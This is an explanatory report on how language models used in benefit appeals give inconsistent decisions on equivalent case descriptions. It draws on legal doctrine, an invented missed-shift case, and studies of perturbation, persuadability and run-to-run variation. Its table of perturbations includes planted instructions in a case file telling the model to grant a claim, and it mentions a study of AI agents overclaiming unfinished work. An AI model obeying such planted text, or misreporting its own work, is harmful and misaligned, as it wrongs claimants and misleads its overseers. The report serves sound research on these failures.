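# Inconsistent decisions by language models on equivalent administrative cases

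## How an unemployment appeal is decided and where a language model comes in

A decision-maker is inconsistent on equivalent cases when it gives different answers to cases that are legally the same. Human officials have always faced this complaint. It has taken a new form now that government agencies are trying out language models (programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, that take in text and produce text in reply) on claims, complaints and appeals. A model works from a written account of the case, and the same facts can be described in more than one way. Two accounts of one worker's dismissal might therefore lead to different decisions, although the law gives no ground for the difference.

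Unemployment insurance in the United States is a useful field for studying the problem. It pays temporary income to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. The programme is based on federal law, but state employees run it under state law, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Law Information* explains. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe the rapid adoption of AI in unemployment insurance, and they built test cases with Colorado's labour department.

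### The steps of a decision

A statute sets conditions for a benefit. An official finds the facts from a record (the forms, letters and testimony in the file), applies the conditions to those facts, and issues a decision with reasons. A higher body may then review the decision.

Many unemployment appeals depend on how the job ended. Of the 1,183 first-level appeals that Oregon decided in November 2025, 277 concerned misconduct and 223 a voluntary quit, according to the State of Oregon's *5130* (2025), a monthly return on benefit appeals. Every state disqualifies a person who quits without good cause, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility*. States define good cause differently, and many limit it to causes connected with the work. A dismissed worker can draw benefits unless the dismissal was for misconduct. Many states rely for their definition of misconduct on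 a 1941 Wisconsin judgment, *Boynton Cab Co. v. Neubeck*, which limited it to "willful or wanton disregard" of the behaviour an employer may expect, or carelessness serious enough to be equally blameworthy.

Federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they deny. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*, one official normally conducts the hearing. This official may be called a referee, examiner or administrative law judge. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation's *Appeals Handbook* (2018) describes the process in Nevada, which uses the title of referee. The worker or the employer has 11 days to appeal the agency's first determination. The referee hears both sides, often by telephone, questions the witnesses, and may admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. Section 612.500 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2021) also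 requires the referee to "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues", so a referee who notices a gap in the evidence should ask about it even if neither party has raised it.

When the two sides contradict each other and the referee has no reason to believe one over the other, the party with the burden of proof loses. A worker who quit must prove good cause by the greater weight of the evidence. An employer who alleges misconduct must prove it by the same standard, after which the worker may have to answer the employer's evidence.

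The referee's written decision states findings of fact and conclusions of law separately. In its job description for referees, the State of Nevada also requires them to explain why they found one party's evidence more credible, and to sign the final decision. Either party may appeal the decision to a Board of Review, whose three members represent labour, employers and the public. Under section 612.515 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2021), the Board must hear the appeal if the referee reversed or modified the agency's determination; otherwise it may decline. The Board usually relies on the evidence the referee heard. The next level of appeal is the courts.

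In *Clark County School District v. Bundley* (2006), the Nevada Supreme Court reviewed a case that had been through all of these stages. A school district had dismissed a teacher, Harriet Bundley, for absence without leave on eight dates in early 2005, after four written admonishments the previous autumn. At the hearing, the dispute narrowed to three dates in February. The principal testified that nobody at the school recalled a call from Bundley on those days. Bundley testified that she had called each time and that she was absent because of a broken foot and a sick daughter. The referee believed the principal and denied benefits, but the Board believed Bundley on the same record and granted them. The court held that the employer carries the burden of proving misconduct and that the Board was free to rely on Bundley's testimony. But it sent the case back because neither the referee nor the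 Board had properly considered whether the unauthorised absences were excessive in themselves. A clear pattern of such absences would raise a presumption of wilful misconduct, which the worker would then have to rebut.

### Rules and standards

A legal condition may be a rule, which sets a definite test such as a deadline, or a standard, such as "good cause", which needs judgement about the circumstances. Nevada's 11-day limit for appeals is a rule, but the agency can extend it for good cause, which is a standard. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation gives a stay in hospital as an example of what might qualify.

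Definitions of a legal standard often include terms that also require judgment. According to Nevada Lawyer's *Unemployment Insurance in Nevada* (2021), a primer for employers, the state's agency takes good cause for quitting to mean that the worker had "no other reasonable alternatives". Someone still has to judge what was reasonable. Past cases give firmer guidance. The primer cites one in which the state's supreme court upheld the refusal of benefits to a worker who stopped coming in after he lost his preferred shift under a new method of choosing shifts.

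To decide whether a worker committed misconduct, Wisconsin's Labor and Industry Review Commission (Wisconsin LIRC) first checks whether the worker did anything on a statutory list. If not, it turns to the general *Boynton Cab* wording. One item on the list is absence on more than two occasions in the 120 days before the dismissal, unless a manual that the worker signed for sets another limit. A clerk could count the absences, but the item applies only if the worker did not give the employer both notice and "valid reasons", in the wording that Wisconsin LIRC quotes. Deciding whether a reason is valid again takes judgement.

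A rule engine is a conventional program that applies a statute written as formal conditions, and it always gives the same output for the same input facts. Afane and colleagues recount that the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on tests such as twenty weeks of employment or a dollar threshold, but failed when the law or the facts were uncertain. They give the example of a worker who quits after the employer cuts the hourly rate from $35 to $25, in a locality where the job pays $32 to $38. Any program can calculate the size of the cut, but Colorado's adjudicators must decide whether it was "unreasonable", considering, among other things, whether it applied to all workers in the same class and how the employer was faring financially. A language model will at least produce an answer to such a question from ordinary prose, without anyone first translating the statute into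 code.

Whether decision-makers agree does not depend only on whether they are applying a rule or a standard. The referee and the Board disagreed on whether Bundley telephoned the school, which is a yes-or-no question.

### What a language model does with a case file

An agency that uses a language model sends it a prompt, a single and often long text that contains instructions, some law, and the case description. The case description is the text on which the decision is based, such as a claim form, a hearing transcript or a summary. The law may come from retrieval, in which a search program selects passages from statutes, regulations and official guidance and copies them into the prompt, so that the model does not depend on the law in its training data. If the search uses the case description as its query, rewording the description can also change which passages the search finds.

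The model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. This draw is known as sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

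*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must choose between "denied" and "granted", and that at temperature 1 it gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If an agency submitted the same file many times, about four in ten answers would be grants. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "denied" approaches 100%, so almost every answer is a denial.

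A low temperature therefore reduces variation between runs on the same text, but different wordings of the same facts can still lead to different decisions. Suppose a rewording moves the probability of "denied" from 60% to 45%. At a temperature near zero, the first wording always leads to a denial and the second always to a grant. An agency that tested its system only by resubmitting identical files would not detect this inconsistency.

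Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They generate each step from the text before it, so an early phrase such as "the claimant ignored the policy" may tilt everything after it towards a denial. An early list of the statutory conditions can help in the same way, by giving later steps conditions to check. The written steps may look much like a referee's reasons, but they may not be what produced the outcome.

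### Four roles for the model

How this affects a claimant depends on the job the agency gives the model. In the most limited role, the model summarises a transcript or file, and an official decides. The model may also recommend an outcome for the official to accept or reject, or draft the findings, conclusions and reasons in a form the official could sign. Finally, the model may make the decision itself, which then takes effect without an official's signature.

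Some earlier classifications are coarser and separate AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) object in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or whole paragraphs of text. The same objection applies to appeals, because a referee can compare a bare recommendation with notes from the hearing, whereas a full draft contains its own version of the facts. In practice the roles overlap. Nevada's tool, for example, turns a hearing transcript into a recommended decision for a referee to check (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*).

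In this report, a language-model adjudicator is a model that outputs or drafts a decision on an individual case, whether or not an official signs it. A model that only summarises the case is not an adjudicator, but it can still affect the outcome, because its summary may omit a material fact, meaning one that can change the outcome under the governing law, and the official may never learn of it.

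### An invented case: the missed shift

The case below is invented, and so is the statute that governs it. The statute takes its main idea from Florida, where misconduct includes "one or more unapproved absences following a written reprimand or warning" about earlier ones, in the clause quoted by the state's appeals commission in R.A.A.C. Order No. 14-04961. The invented provision reads:

> Where an employer dismissed a worker for missing a shift, the agency shall deny benefits if the employer proves that (a) the worker gave no notice before the shift began, and (b) in the twelve months before that shift the employer had given the worker a written warning about an earlier absence without notice. The agency shall nevertheless pay benefits if the worker proves good cause for giving no notice. In every other case of dismissal for a missed shift, the agency shall pay benefits.

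The facts, all from one year except where they go back further, are these:

1. The claimant packed orders at a warehouse for three years.
2. The claimant had signed the warehouse's policy, under which a worker who cannot work a shift must telephone the supervisor before it begins.
3. On 5 March the warehouse gave the claimant a written warning for missing the shift of 3 March without telephoning.
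4. On 14 June the claimant did not come to work for a shift that began at 6 a.m.
5. The claimant's car would not start on the morning of 14 June.
6. The claimant had a charged telephone at hand throughout that morning.
7. The claimant first telephoned the supervisor at 9.10 a.m. on 14 June.
8. On 15 June the warehouse dismissed the claimant for missing the shift of 14 June.

Fact 8 brings the case under the provision. Conditions (a) and (b) are rules. Facts 4 and 7 satisfy (a), and fact 3 satisfies (b). Good cause is a standard, and facts 2, 5 and 6 are relevant to it. The car explains why the claimant did not get to work, but the claimant knew the policy and had a working telephone, so a referee would very probably find no good cause for the failure to call. Fact 1 makes no difference, and the correct decision is a denial.

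A referee or a model might meet this case in any of five versions. Version A uses the employer's wording:

> The claimant packed orders for us for three years and had signed our call-in policy, which requires anyone who cannot work to telephone their supervisor before the shift starts. On 3 March the claimant failed to turn up and never called, so on 5 March we had to issue a written warning. On 14 June it happened again. The claimant missed our 6 a.m. shift, and we heard nothing until 9.10. The car would not start, but the claimant had a charged phone to hand all morning. We dismissed the claimant the next day for missing the shift.

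Version B uses the claimant's wording:

> After three years packing orders at the warehouse, I lost my job over one shift. On 14 June my car would not start and I never made it in for my 6 a.m. shift. I had my phone on me all morning, charged, and I first rang my supervisor at 9.10 to explain. I had signed the policy about phoning the supervisor before a shift you can't work. I'd also had a written warning on 5 March for missing my 3 March shift without phoning. On 15 June they dismissed me for missing the shift the day before.

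Version C gives the facts in reverse order:

> On 15 June the warehouse dismissed the claimant for missing the shift of 14 June. The claimant first telephoned the supervisor at 9.10 a.m. on 14 June. The claimant had a charged telephone at hand throughout that morning. The claimant's car would not start that morning. The claimant missed a shift that began at 6 a.m. on 14 June. On 5 March the warehouse gave the claimant a written warning for missing the shift of 3 March without telephoning. The claimant had signed the warehouse's policy, which required a worker who could not work a shift to telephone the supervisor before it began. The claimant packed orders at the warehouse for three years.

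Version D contains facts 1 to 8 in their original order, with an irrelevant detail between facts 3 and 4:

> The warehouse repainted its loading doors in May.

Version E leaves out the written warning:

> The claimant packed orders at a warehouse for three years and had signed its policy that workers who cannot work a shift must telephone the supervisor before it begins. On 14 June the claimant missed a shift that began at 6 a.m. The claimant's car would not start that morning. The claimant had a charged telephone at hand all morning and first called the supervisor at 9.10 a.m. The warehouse dismissed the claimant on 15 June for missing the shift.

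Versions A to D state the same material facts, so the correct decision on each is a denial. In version E the employer has not proved condition (b), and if the record closes there, the agency must pay. The wording of version E does not show that a fact is missing. A referee with a duty like the one in Nevada would ask the employer about earlier warnings before closing the record. A model that receives version E as a finished file can at most point out that the file does not mention earlier warnings, and only if its instructions allow an answer other than "denied" or "granted".

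## When two descriptions describe the same case

Two case descriptions are equivalent when they state the same material facts under the same law, so both should receive the same decision. In the missed-shift case, versions A to D are equivalent to one another, but not to version E. Counting a model's inconsistent decisions requires applying this definition to many pairs of descriptions, some of which are much harder to classify than the ones in this case.

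### A formal statement

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, put the requirement in symbols. Let *x* be the original case and *f* the model, so that *f*(*x*) is the model's decision. Let τ be a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to a case description, and τ(*x*) the changed description. If τ preserves the material facts and the applicable law, the decision should stay the same:

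*f*(*x*) = *f*(τ(*x*))

If τ changes a material condition, the model should give the new correct answer, *y*_τ:

*f*(τ(*x*)) = *y*_τ

For the first kind of change, Chen and colleagues measure invariance, the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice. One minus this share is the flip rate, the probability that two equivalent descriptions receive different decisions. (An experimenter has to separate this from the variation that sampling causes.)

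When a material condition changes, checking that the model's answer also changed is not enough. Suppose a model grants benefits on version D, which includes the warning, and denies them on version E, which omits it. Both decisions are wrong, but one formula in the paper, for "change alignment", would count this as a success. A separate measure, "statute correctness", requires the answer to match the new correct one exactly.

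Whether two descriptions count as the same case depends on which facts are material. Chen and colleagues, who work on Chinese criminal law, settle this by writing each statute as a set of conditions. They describe a case by its suspect, victim, acts, harmful results, mental state and qualifying circumstances, and list legally irrelevant attributes separately. No condition may refer to those attributes, so two cases that differ only in them fall under the same provisions.

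A similar list for the missed-shift statute would contain the reason for the dismissal, the time of the first notice, the date and subject of any written warning, and the facts relevant to good cause. A description may affirm an entry, deny it or leave it out, as version E leaves out the warning.

The same kind of fact can be material under one provision and irrelevant under another. Chen and colleagues count "prior unrelated behavior" as irrelevant but recidivism as material, and under the Chinese article on recidivism it matters whether an earlier sentence falls within the past five years. Similarly, the warehouse's warning would no longer count if it were fourteen months old. Some edits change a listed fact but not the correct decision. If the claimant had first telephoned at 8.40 instead of 9.10, the call would still have been too late. The two descriptions would not be strictly equivalent,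 since the length of the silence might slightly affect whether there was good cause, but the correct decision would very probably still be a denial.

### Changes that should and should not matter

Chen and colleagues sort perturbations into nine families. The right-hand column below adds invented counterparts from the missed-shift case.

| Family | Examples from Chen and colleagues | Counterpart in the missed-shift case |
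|---|---|---|
| **Decision should stay the same** | | |
| Extra-legal attributes | Gender, ethnicity, wealth, level of court, publicity | The claimant's sex |
| Surface form | Paraphrase, reordering, style, irrelevant background | Versions A to D |
| Governing rule | Inapplicable statutes, invented authorities | A passage on voluntary quits in the prompt |
| Fact extraction | Immaterial edits, equivalent wording of an element | A flat battery instead of a broken starter |
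| Conclusion | Irrelevant expert opinion, emotive framing, planted instructions | A line in the file telling the model to grant the claim |
| **Decision should follow the new facts** | | |
| Statutory elements | Conduct, amounts, harm, causation | A call at 5.50 a.m. |
| Mental state | Intent, negligence, knowledge | A claimant who had never seen the call-in policy |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, surrender, recidivism | A claimant who was unconscious until 9 a.m. |
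| Similar statutes | Theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | A resignation instead of a dismissal |

Real edits sometimes span more than one family. Chen and colleagues list 65 perturbations under "expression" and 29 under "noise", which sound harmless, but they mark 41.5% of the first group and 55.2% of the second as changing the correct answer. This is probably because one perturbation can combine several edits. Their sample record adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to a bribery case at once. An experimenter therefore has to establish the correct decision for each pair of texts rather than infer it from the category name.

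### Like cases and the duty of consistency

The principle behind the equations is much older than language models. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats justice in distribution as a kind of equality, and says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the idea in "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he gives the leading precept of justice as "Treat like cases alike" and adds that different cases call for different treatment. Chen and colleagues' two equations correspond to the two halves of this precept.

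Hart argues that the precept to treat like cases alike is an "empty form" by itself. Any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so somebody has to decide which resemblances count. People who criticise a law as unjust may never agree on this. Officials who apply the law have an easier task, because the law specifies the relevant resemblances. A law against murder, for example, applies to murderers whatever their hair colour. For Hart, applying a law justly means applying the same general rule to different cases "without prejudice, interest, or caprice", and officials can do this even when the law is bad. If a model denies version A and grants version B, caprice is the closest of the three. Researchers who study automated decisions usually call this arbitrariness, meaning variation that depends on incidental features of the text or the run and favours no group.

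Courts require government agencies to treat like cases alike. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit called this a fundamental norm of administrative procedure. An agency that makes an exception in one case must do the same in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction".

The same court applied this norm to a "good cause" test in July 2026, in *American Whitewater v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, with a majority opinion by Senior Circuit Judge Rogers (2026). American Whitewater, a river conservation group, had asked to join a proceeding about a Missouri dam almost nine months after the deadline, explaining that it had only recently heard of the matter. The Commission refused, holding that ignorance of a publicly announced proceeding is not good cause and that without good cause it need not consider anything else. The court accepted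 that reading of the rule. But the group cited four cases in which the Commission had admitted latecomers who gave no better reason, and the Commission had never explained the difference.

A dissenting judge thought the cases were easy to tell apart because every such request depends on its own facts. Rogers replied that this reasoning would excuse any agency, since an agency can almost always find some fact that distinguishes two cases. The Commission's lawyers pointed to the length of the delay, but the court would not rely on it because the Commission had not given that reason when it refused. Rogers also faulted the rules the Commission applied, not the differing outcomes. An agency may reach different results in two cases if it can say which stated factor separates them.

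In British law, a complaint of inconsistency carries less weight on its own. In a 2018 case that the Gallaher Group brought against the competition regulator, the UK Supreme Court treated consistency as a "general axiom of rational behaviour", as Carter reports in *Public and regulatory*. But according to Goudie's *Administrative Law Principles* (2018), the court did not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law. The person complaining generally has to show that the decision was irrational.

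These cases compare the treatment of different parties. American Whitewater, for example, could point to other groups that the Commission had let in. When a model decides differently on two equivalent descriptions, both decisions concern the same party, and one of them exists only in a test. A claimant whose case reaches the model as version A gets one decision and cannot know what version B would have produced.

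### Pairs that are hard to classify

Versions A to D are easy to compare because nobody disputes the facts. But a referee's file usually contains testimony, so more of the wording can matter.

Suppose the claimant testifies, "I rang at ten to six," and a rewrite changes this to "I think I rang at about ten to six." The employer must prove that no notice came before the shift, and a witness's certainty affects the weight of the evidence, so the rewrite may have weakened the claimant's case. Hedging is an unreliable sign of doubt, though, since some people hedge out of politeness. Once the referee has found that the call came at 5.50, adding "it appears that" to the start of a summary changes only its style.

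Hardship stories can also make it difficult to tell whether two descriptions describe the same case. Under the missed-shift statute, being behind with the rent is irrelevant, but a night in hospital with a sick child might explain why the claimant did not telephone. "It had been a terrible night with my daughter" is ambiguous, and a referee could ask what happened. An experimenter who treats the sentence as irrelevant emotion may fault a model for responding to a possible good cause.

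Sentences can be reordered without changing the case only if the text fixes the order of events in some other way. Version C tells the events in reverse but keeps the dates. Suppose a description without dates reads, "The claimant missed a shift without calling. The warehouse gave the claimant a written warning." Most readers would assume that the warning followed the absence. If the sentences are swapped, the warning seems to come first, as condition (b) requires.

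Some details are not relevant to any condition in the statute but help a referee decide whom to believe. Suppose the claimant testifies that a call took place at 5.50 but wrote 9.10 on the original claim form. A list drawn only from the statute would omit that discrepancy, which could decide the appeal in a dispute like Harriet Bundley's.

All four examples depend on whether a description reports findings or evidence. Findings can be compared using a list of the facts relevant to the statute's conditions. For evidence, the list must also record who asserted what, how firmly they asserted it, and anything that affects credibility. A test that doesn't specify which kind of description it uses will count some justified changes of decision as flips.

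### The same facts from a better advocate

Two parties can also agree on the facts and differ in how well they argue. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of argument affects a language model acting as judge. Suttle and Lillis used fifteen appellate cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

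Four language models, acting as advocates, each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200. For half of these arguments, the advocate also received a summary of the arguments from the real case. The judge models then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials across twenty combinations of model and reasoning setting, using models from late 2025 and earlier.

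Because chance decided which advocate argued which side, each advocate should win half the time if skill makes no difference. For a pair of advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other, persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A value of 0 means an even split, 0.25 means one advocate wins 75% of the trials, and 0.5 means one advocate always wins. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, averaged over all pairs of advocates, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to just over 90%.

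These figures do not by themselves prove that the models broke the equivalence condition, because the arguments differed even though the facts and the law were the same, and a decision-maker ought to be open to argument. Suttle and Lillis connect this to the right to be heard, which would be worthless if no argument could change the judge's mind. They distinguish between an advocate who succeeds by raising a point the judge would have missed, which can improve the decision, and one who succeeds by making the same point in more convincing prose, which gives the judge no new reason.

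The evidence suggests that content plays some part. In eight match-ups, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen the arguments from the real case. That one won more often in all eight, taking 51% to 68% of the trials. But most of these differences were not statistically significant on their own, and the results don't show how much of the overall effect comes from content and how much from style. Two law graduates also judged 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little better than chance. Like the judge models, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. Because the graduates agreed so little, this difference is weak evidence that the judge models were rewarding the wrong qualities.

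A low persuadability score does not prove good judgement. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of any set-up, but it changed its initial answer in 82% of trials when it heard only an argument against that answer. Suttle and Lillis infer that small models like this one may seem steady when two advocates argue opposite sides because they cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

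Suttle and Lillis tested equivalence more directly by rerunning the trials in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were the advocates, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The facts, the law and the arguments stayed the same, so the decision should have too. It changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model.

Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. As a baseline, the judges were also given the cases without any arguments. GPT-5.1, on its low reasoning setting, gave its more common answer 89% of the time. At that rate, up to about 20% of pairs of runs could differ (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), so its 14% of reversals could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget gave its more common answer 97% of the time, which allows up to about 6%, yet it reversed 18% of its decisions. The order of the arguments probably did affect that model, though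 a baseline that included the arguments would have been a better test.

One place to draw the line in benefit appeals is between new points and better prose. If a lawyer notices that the warehouse's warning was for lateness and not an absence, the claimant ought to win, and the lawyer's submission is not equivalent to one that misses this. When two submissions make the same points about the same facts, the more polished one should not do better. Suttle and Lillis regard how much influence is too much as ultimately a political question, because the answer affects how the justice system treats people who are less able to argue for themselves.

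### Whether any description is neutral

A lawyer might object that treating the two versions as the same case assumes what a referee has to decide. The claimant "failed to turn up" in version A and "never made it in" in version B. Saying that a worker "gave no notice" already applies condition (a), because someone has judged that no earlier message counted as notice. Every account selects and characterises facts, and much of deciding a case is choosing among accounts. If so, no two descriptions are neutral versions of one case, and a model may be right to respond to the difference.

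A worked example from Chen and colleagues shows how much can depend on the way facts are characterised. In the case text, a man accused of selling two grams of methamphetamine had a history of administrative detentions and compulsory detoxification, and he confessed after his arrest. The language models that extract facts for their system, LexGuard, recorded the detentions as earlier convictions and the arrest as a voluntary surrender. Under the articles the system then applied, a recent conviction calls for heavier punishment and a surrender may allow a lighter one.

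Two descriptions can be equivalent without being neutral, provided they agree on a stated list of material facts. Versions A and B are both partisan, but a reader with the list can confirm that each gives the missed shift, the warning of 5 March, the call at 9.10, the charged telephone and the signed policy. A reader could also use such a list to find the mistakes in the drug case, because "earlier conviction" and "voluntary surrender" would be separate entries and the original text supports neither. Checking a text against the list still takes judgement, so experimenters need to audit whether their rewrites kept the facts. But the list narrows a dispute about equivalence to a particular entry, which lawyers can argue about and resolve.

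The reply is weaker for standards, because nobody can list in advance everything that might count as good cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet extend to open-textured norms. An experimenter can still ask adjudicators to agree on a finite list for a particular test case. The flip rate is then relative to that list, and someone who thinks an omitted detail was material can reject the result for that case. The majority in *American Whitewater* handled a similar problem by holding the agency to the factors it had stated. An agency that publishes its list before a test cannot excuse a flip afterwards by claiming that an unlisted detail, such as the colour of the loading doors, was material.

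### Error and unequal treatment

If the law allows only one answer in a case and a model decides two equivalent descriptions of it differently, at least one of the decisions is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least half the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the model contradicts itself. Suppose a model decides two equivalent descriptions of each of 100 cases and contradicts itself in ten. At least ten of the 200 decisions are wrong, so the error rate is at least 5%. The flip rate sets no upper limit on the error rate. A model that denied every claim would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly deny every eligible worker.

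Where the law leaves the decision-maker a choice, a contradiction does not prove that either decision was wrong. For example, under Colorado's test of an "unreasonable" pay cut, two careful adjudicators might disagree about a cut from $35 an hour to $31 where the usual rate starts at $32, and each might write a sound decision. If a model grants the claim in one wording and denies it in another, the objection is that it treated like cases differently for no legal reason.

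Philosophers disagree about how often the law leaves such a choice. Hart held that the law has gaps, in which judges "exercise a limited law-creating discretion" (quoted in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*). His critic Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer. On Dworkin's view, nearly every flip would involve an error, though often nobody could prove which decision was wrong.

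Complaints of error and of unequal treatment also call for different remedies. An agency can correct an error by replacing the wrong decision with the right one. To remedy unequal treatment, it must either give a reason that distinguishes the cases or take the same approach to both. In *American Whitewater*, the court set aside the Commission's orders and told it to reconsider and explain itself, but did not require it to admit the group.

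A single case can prompt either complaint, so it helps to read the reasons as well as the outcome. If a model grants version B of the missed-shift case because it overlooked the written warning, it has made an error about a rule. If it grants version B because it treats a car breakdown as an excuse for a late call, it has applied a standard in a way that a few referees might defend, but the decision is still inconsistent with its denial of version A.

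## Deciding the same file twice and measuring disagreement

If a model denies version A of the missed-shift case and grants version B, the change of wording may be responsible. But a model that draws its tokens at random might also have granted version A on a second attempt, and an experimenter can find out only by submitting the same text more than once. Repeatability means that a model gives the same decision each time it receives identical text, which is different from consistency across equivalent descriptions.

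A model can be repeatable without being consistent. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random on every request. The second always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it answers A to half of all prompts and B to the rest. Repeating a prompt reveals the variation in the first model's answers, but the second model's answers vary only when the prompt changes.

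### Why identical text can lead to different decisions

The most obvious cause of disagreement is sampling, the random draw that selects each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation in AI systems, explains that software computes these draws from a starting number called a seed. The same seed, model, text and numerical conditions will produce the same output. At a temperature of zero, the software normally takes the most probable token instead of drawing one, but commercial services can still return different answers to identical requests.

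Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example that starts with 10²⁰. Adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on how many requests the server processes together. That number varies with how busy the service is, so a claimant's result could depend on how many other people were using it.

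Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending an open model the same request for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each text then continued from its own wording. When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in a fixed order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The replacement routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open program for running models, so an agency that hosts its own model can get identical outputs from identical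 requests if it accepts the delay.

Rounding changes the chosen token only where two candidates nearly tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In another set-up, batching altered more than half of the score gaps for texts of 256 tokens and none for texts of 512. Results from a trial that used files of a single length could therefore look perfectly repeatable even if results for other files would not be.

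Intermediate reasoning, which a service may hide from the user, can add to the variation. Hydari and Iqbal treat it as a longer chain of sampled tokens, which gives two runs more places to diverge before reaching a decision. Variation can also come from outside the model. A provider may update the model between runs, or a search program may retrieve different passages of law, so that the model receives different text each time.

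### Hard legal questions asked twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured repeatability on 500 US federal appeals court cases, each with one dissenting judge. They used a language model to condense each case to five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each side's best arguments, and to change the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked three models which party should win, giving each model every synopsis 20 times at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

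A legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had contradicted itself and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case about commercial speech, for example, depended on whether a restriction was more extensive than necessary, and a model answered that question differently when it upheld the restriction than when it ruled against it. An official who reviewed only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also reached the opposite conclusion.

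The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. An agency that switched model suppliers would therefore change which claimants faced an unpredictable decision, as well as how many.

These were close cases and the models are now old. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them, a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though o1 ran at a fixed temperature of 1. But Feng and colleagues found that switching on a model's reasoning increased the variation between runs.

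Experiments on newer models have mostly used a different task, grading text that other AI systems wrote. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs at a rate of 0.13% on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5% to 10%, although both ran on the same cloud platform. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent had been honest about work it left unfinished, repeating the judgment eight times for each of 774 items. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 items (91.1%).

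Some products, such as Jev, are "decision models", which select from fixed options and attach a probability to each instead of writing an answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that about 3% of Jev's verdicts on one set of items changed at least once in five passes, always on items where its average probability lay between 0.4 and 0.6. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to each of five decision models. Four gave the same decision both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. Repeatability thus depends heavily on the system, and within a system, decisions change mainly on close calls.

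### Ranking homeless households

Agencies that ration a scarce service must rank applicants, and a model can also rank them inconsistently. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Street-Level AI*, using real intake questionnaires from St. Louis, where officials score the answers to help decide which homeless households get intensive housing support. The main score, the VI-SPDAT, measures vulnerability, and a second score measures medical frailty.

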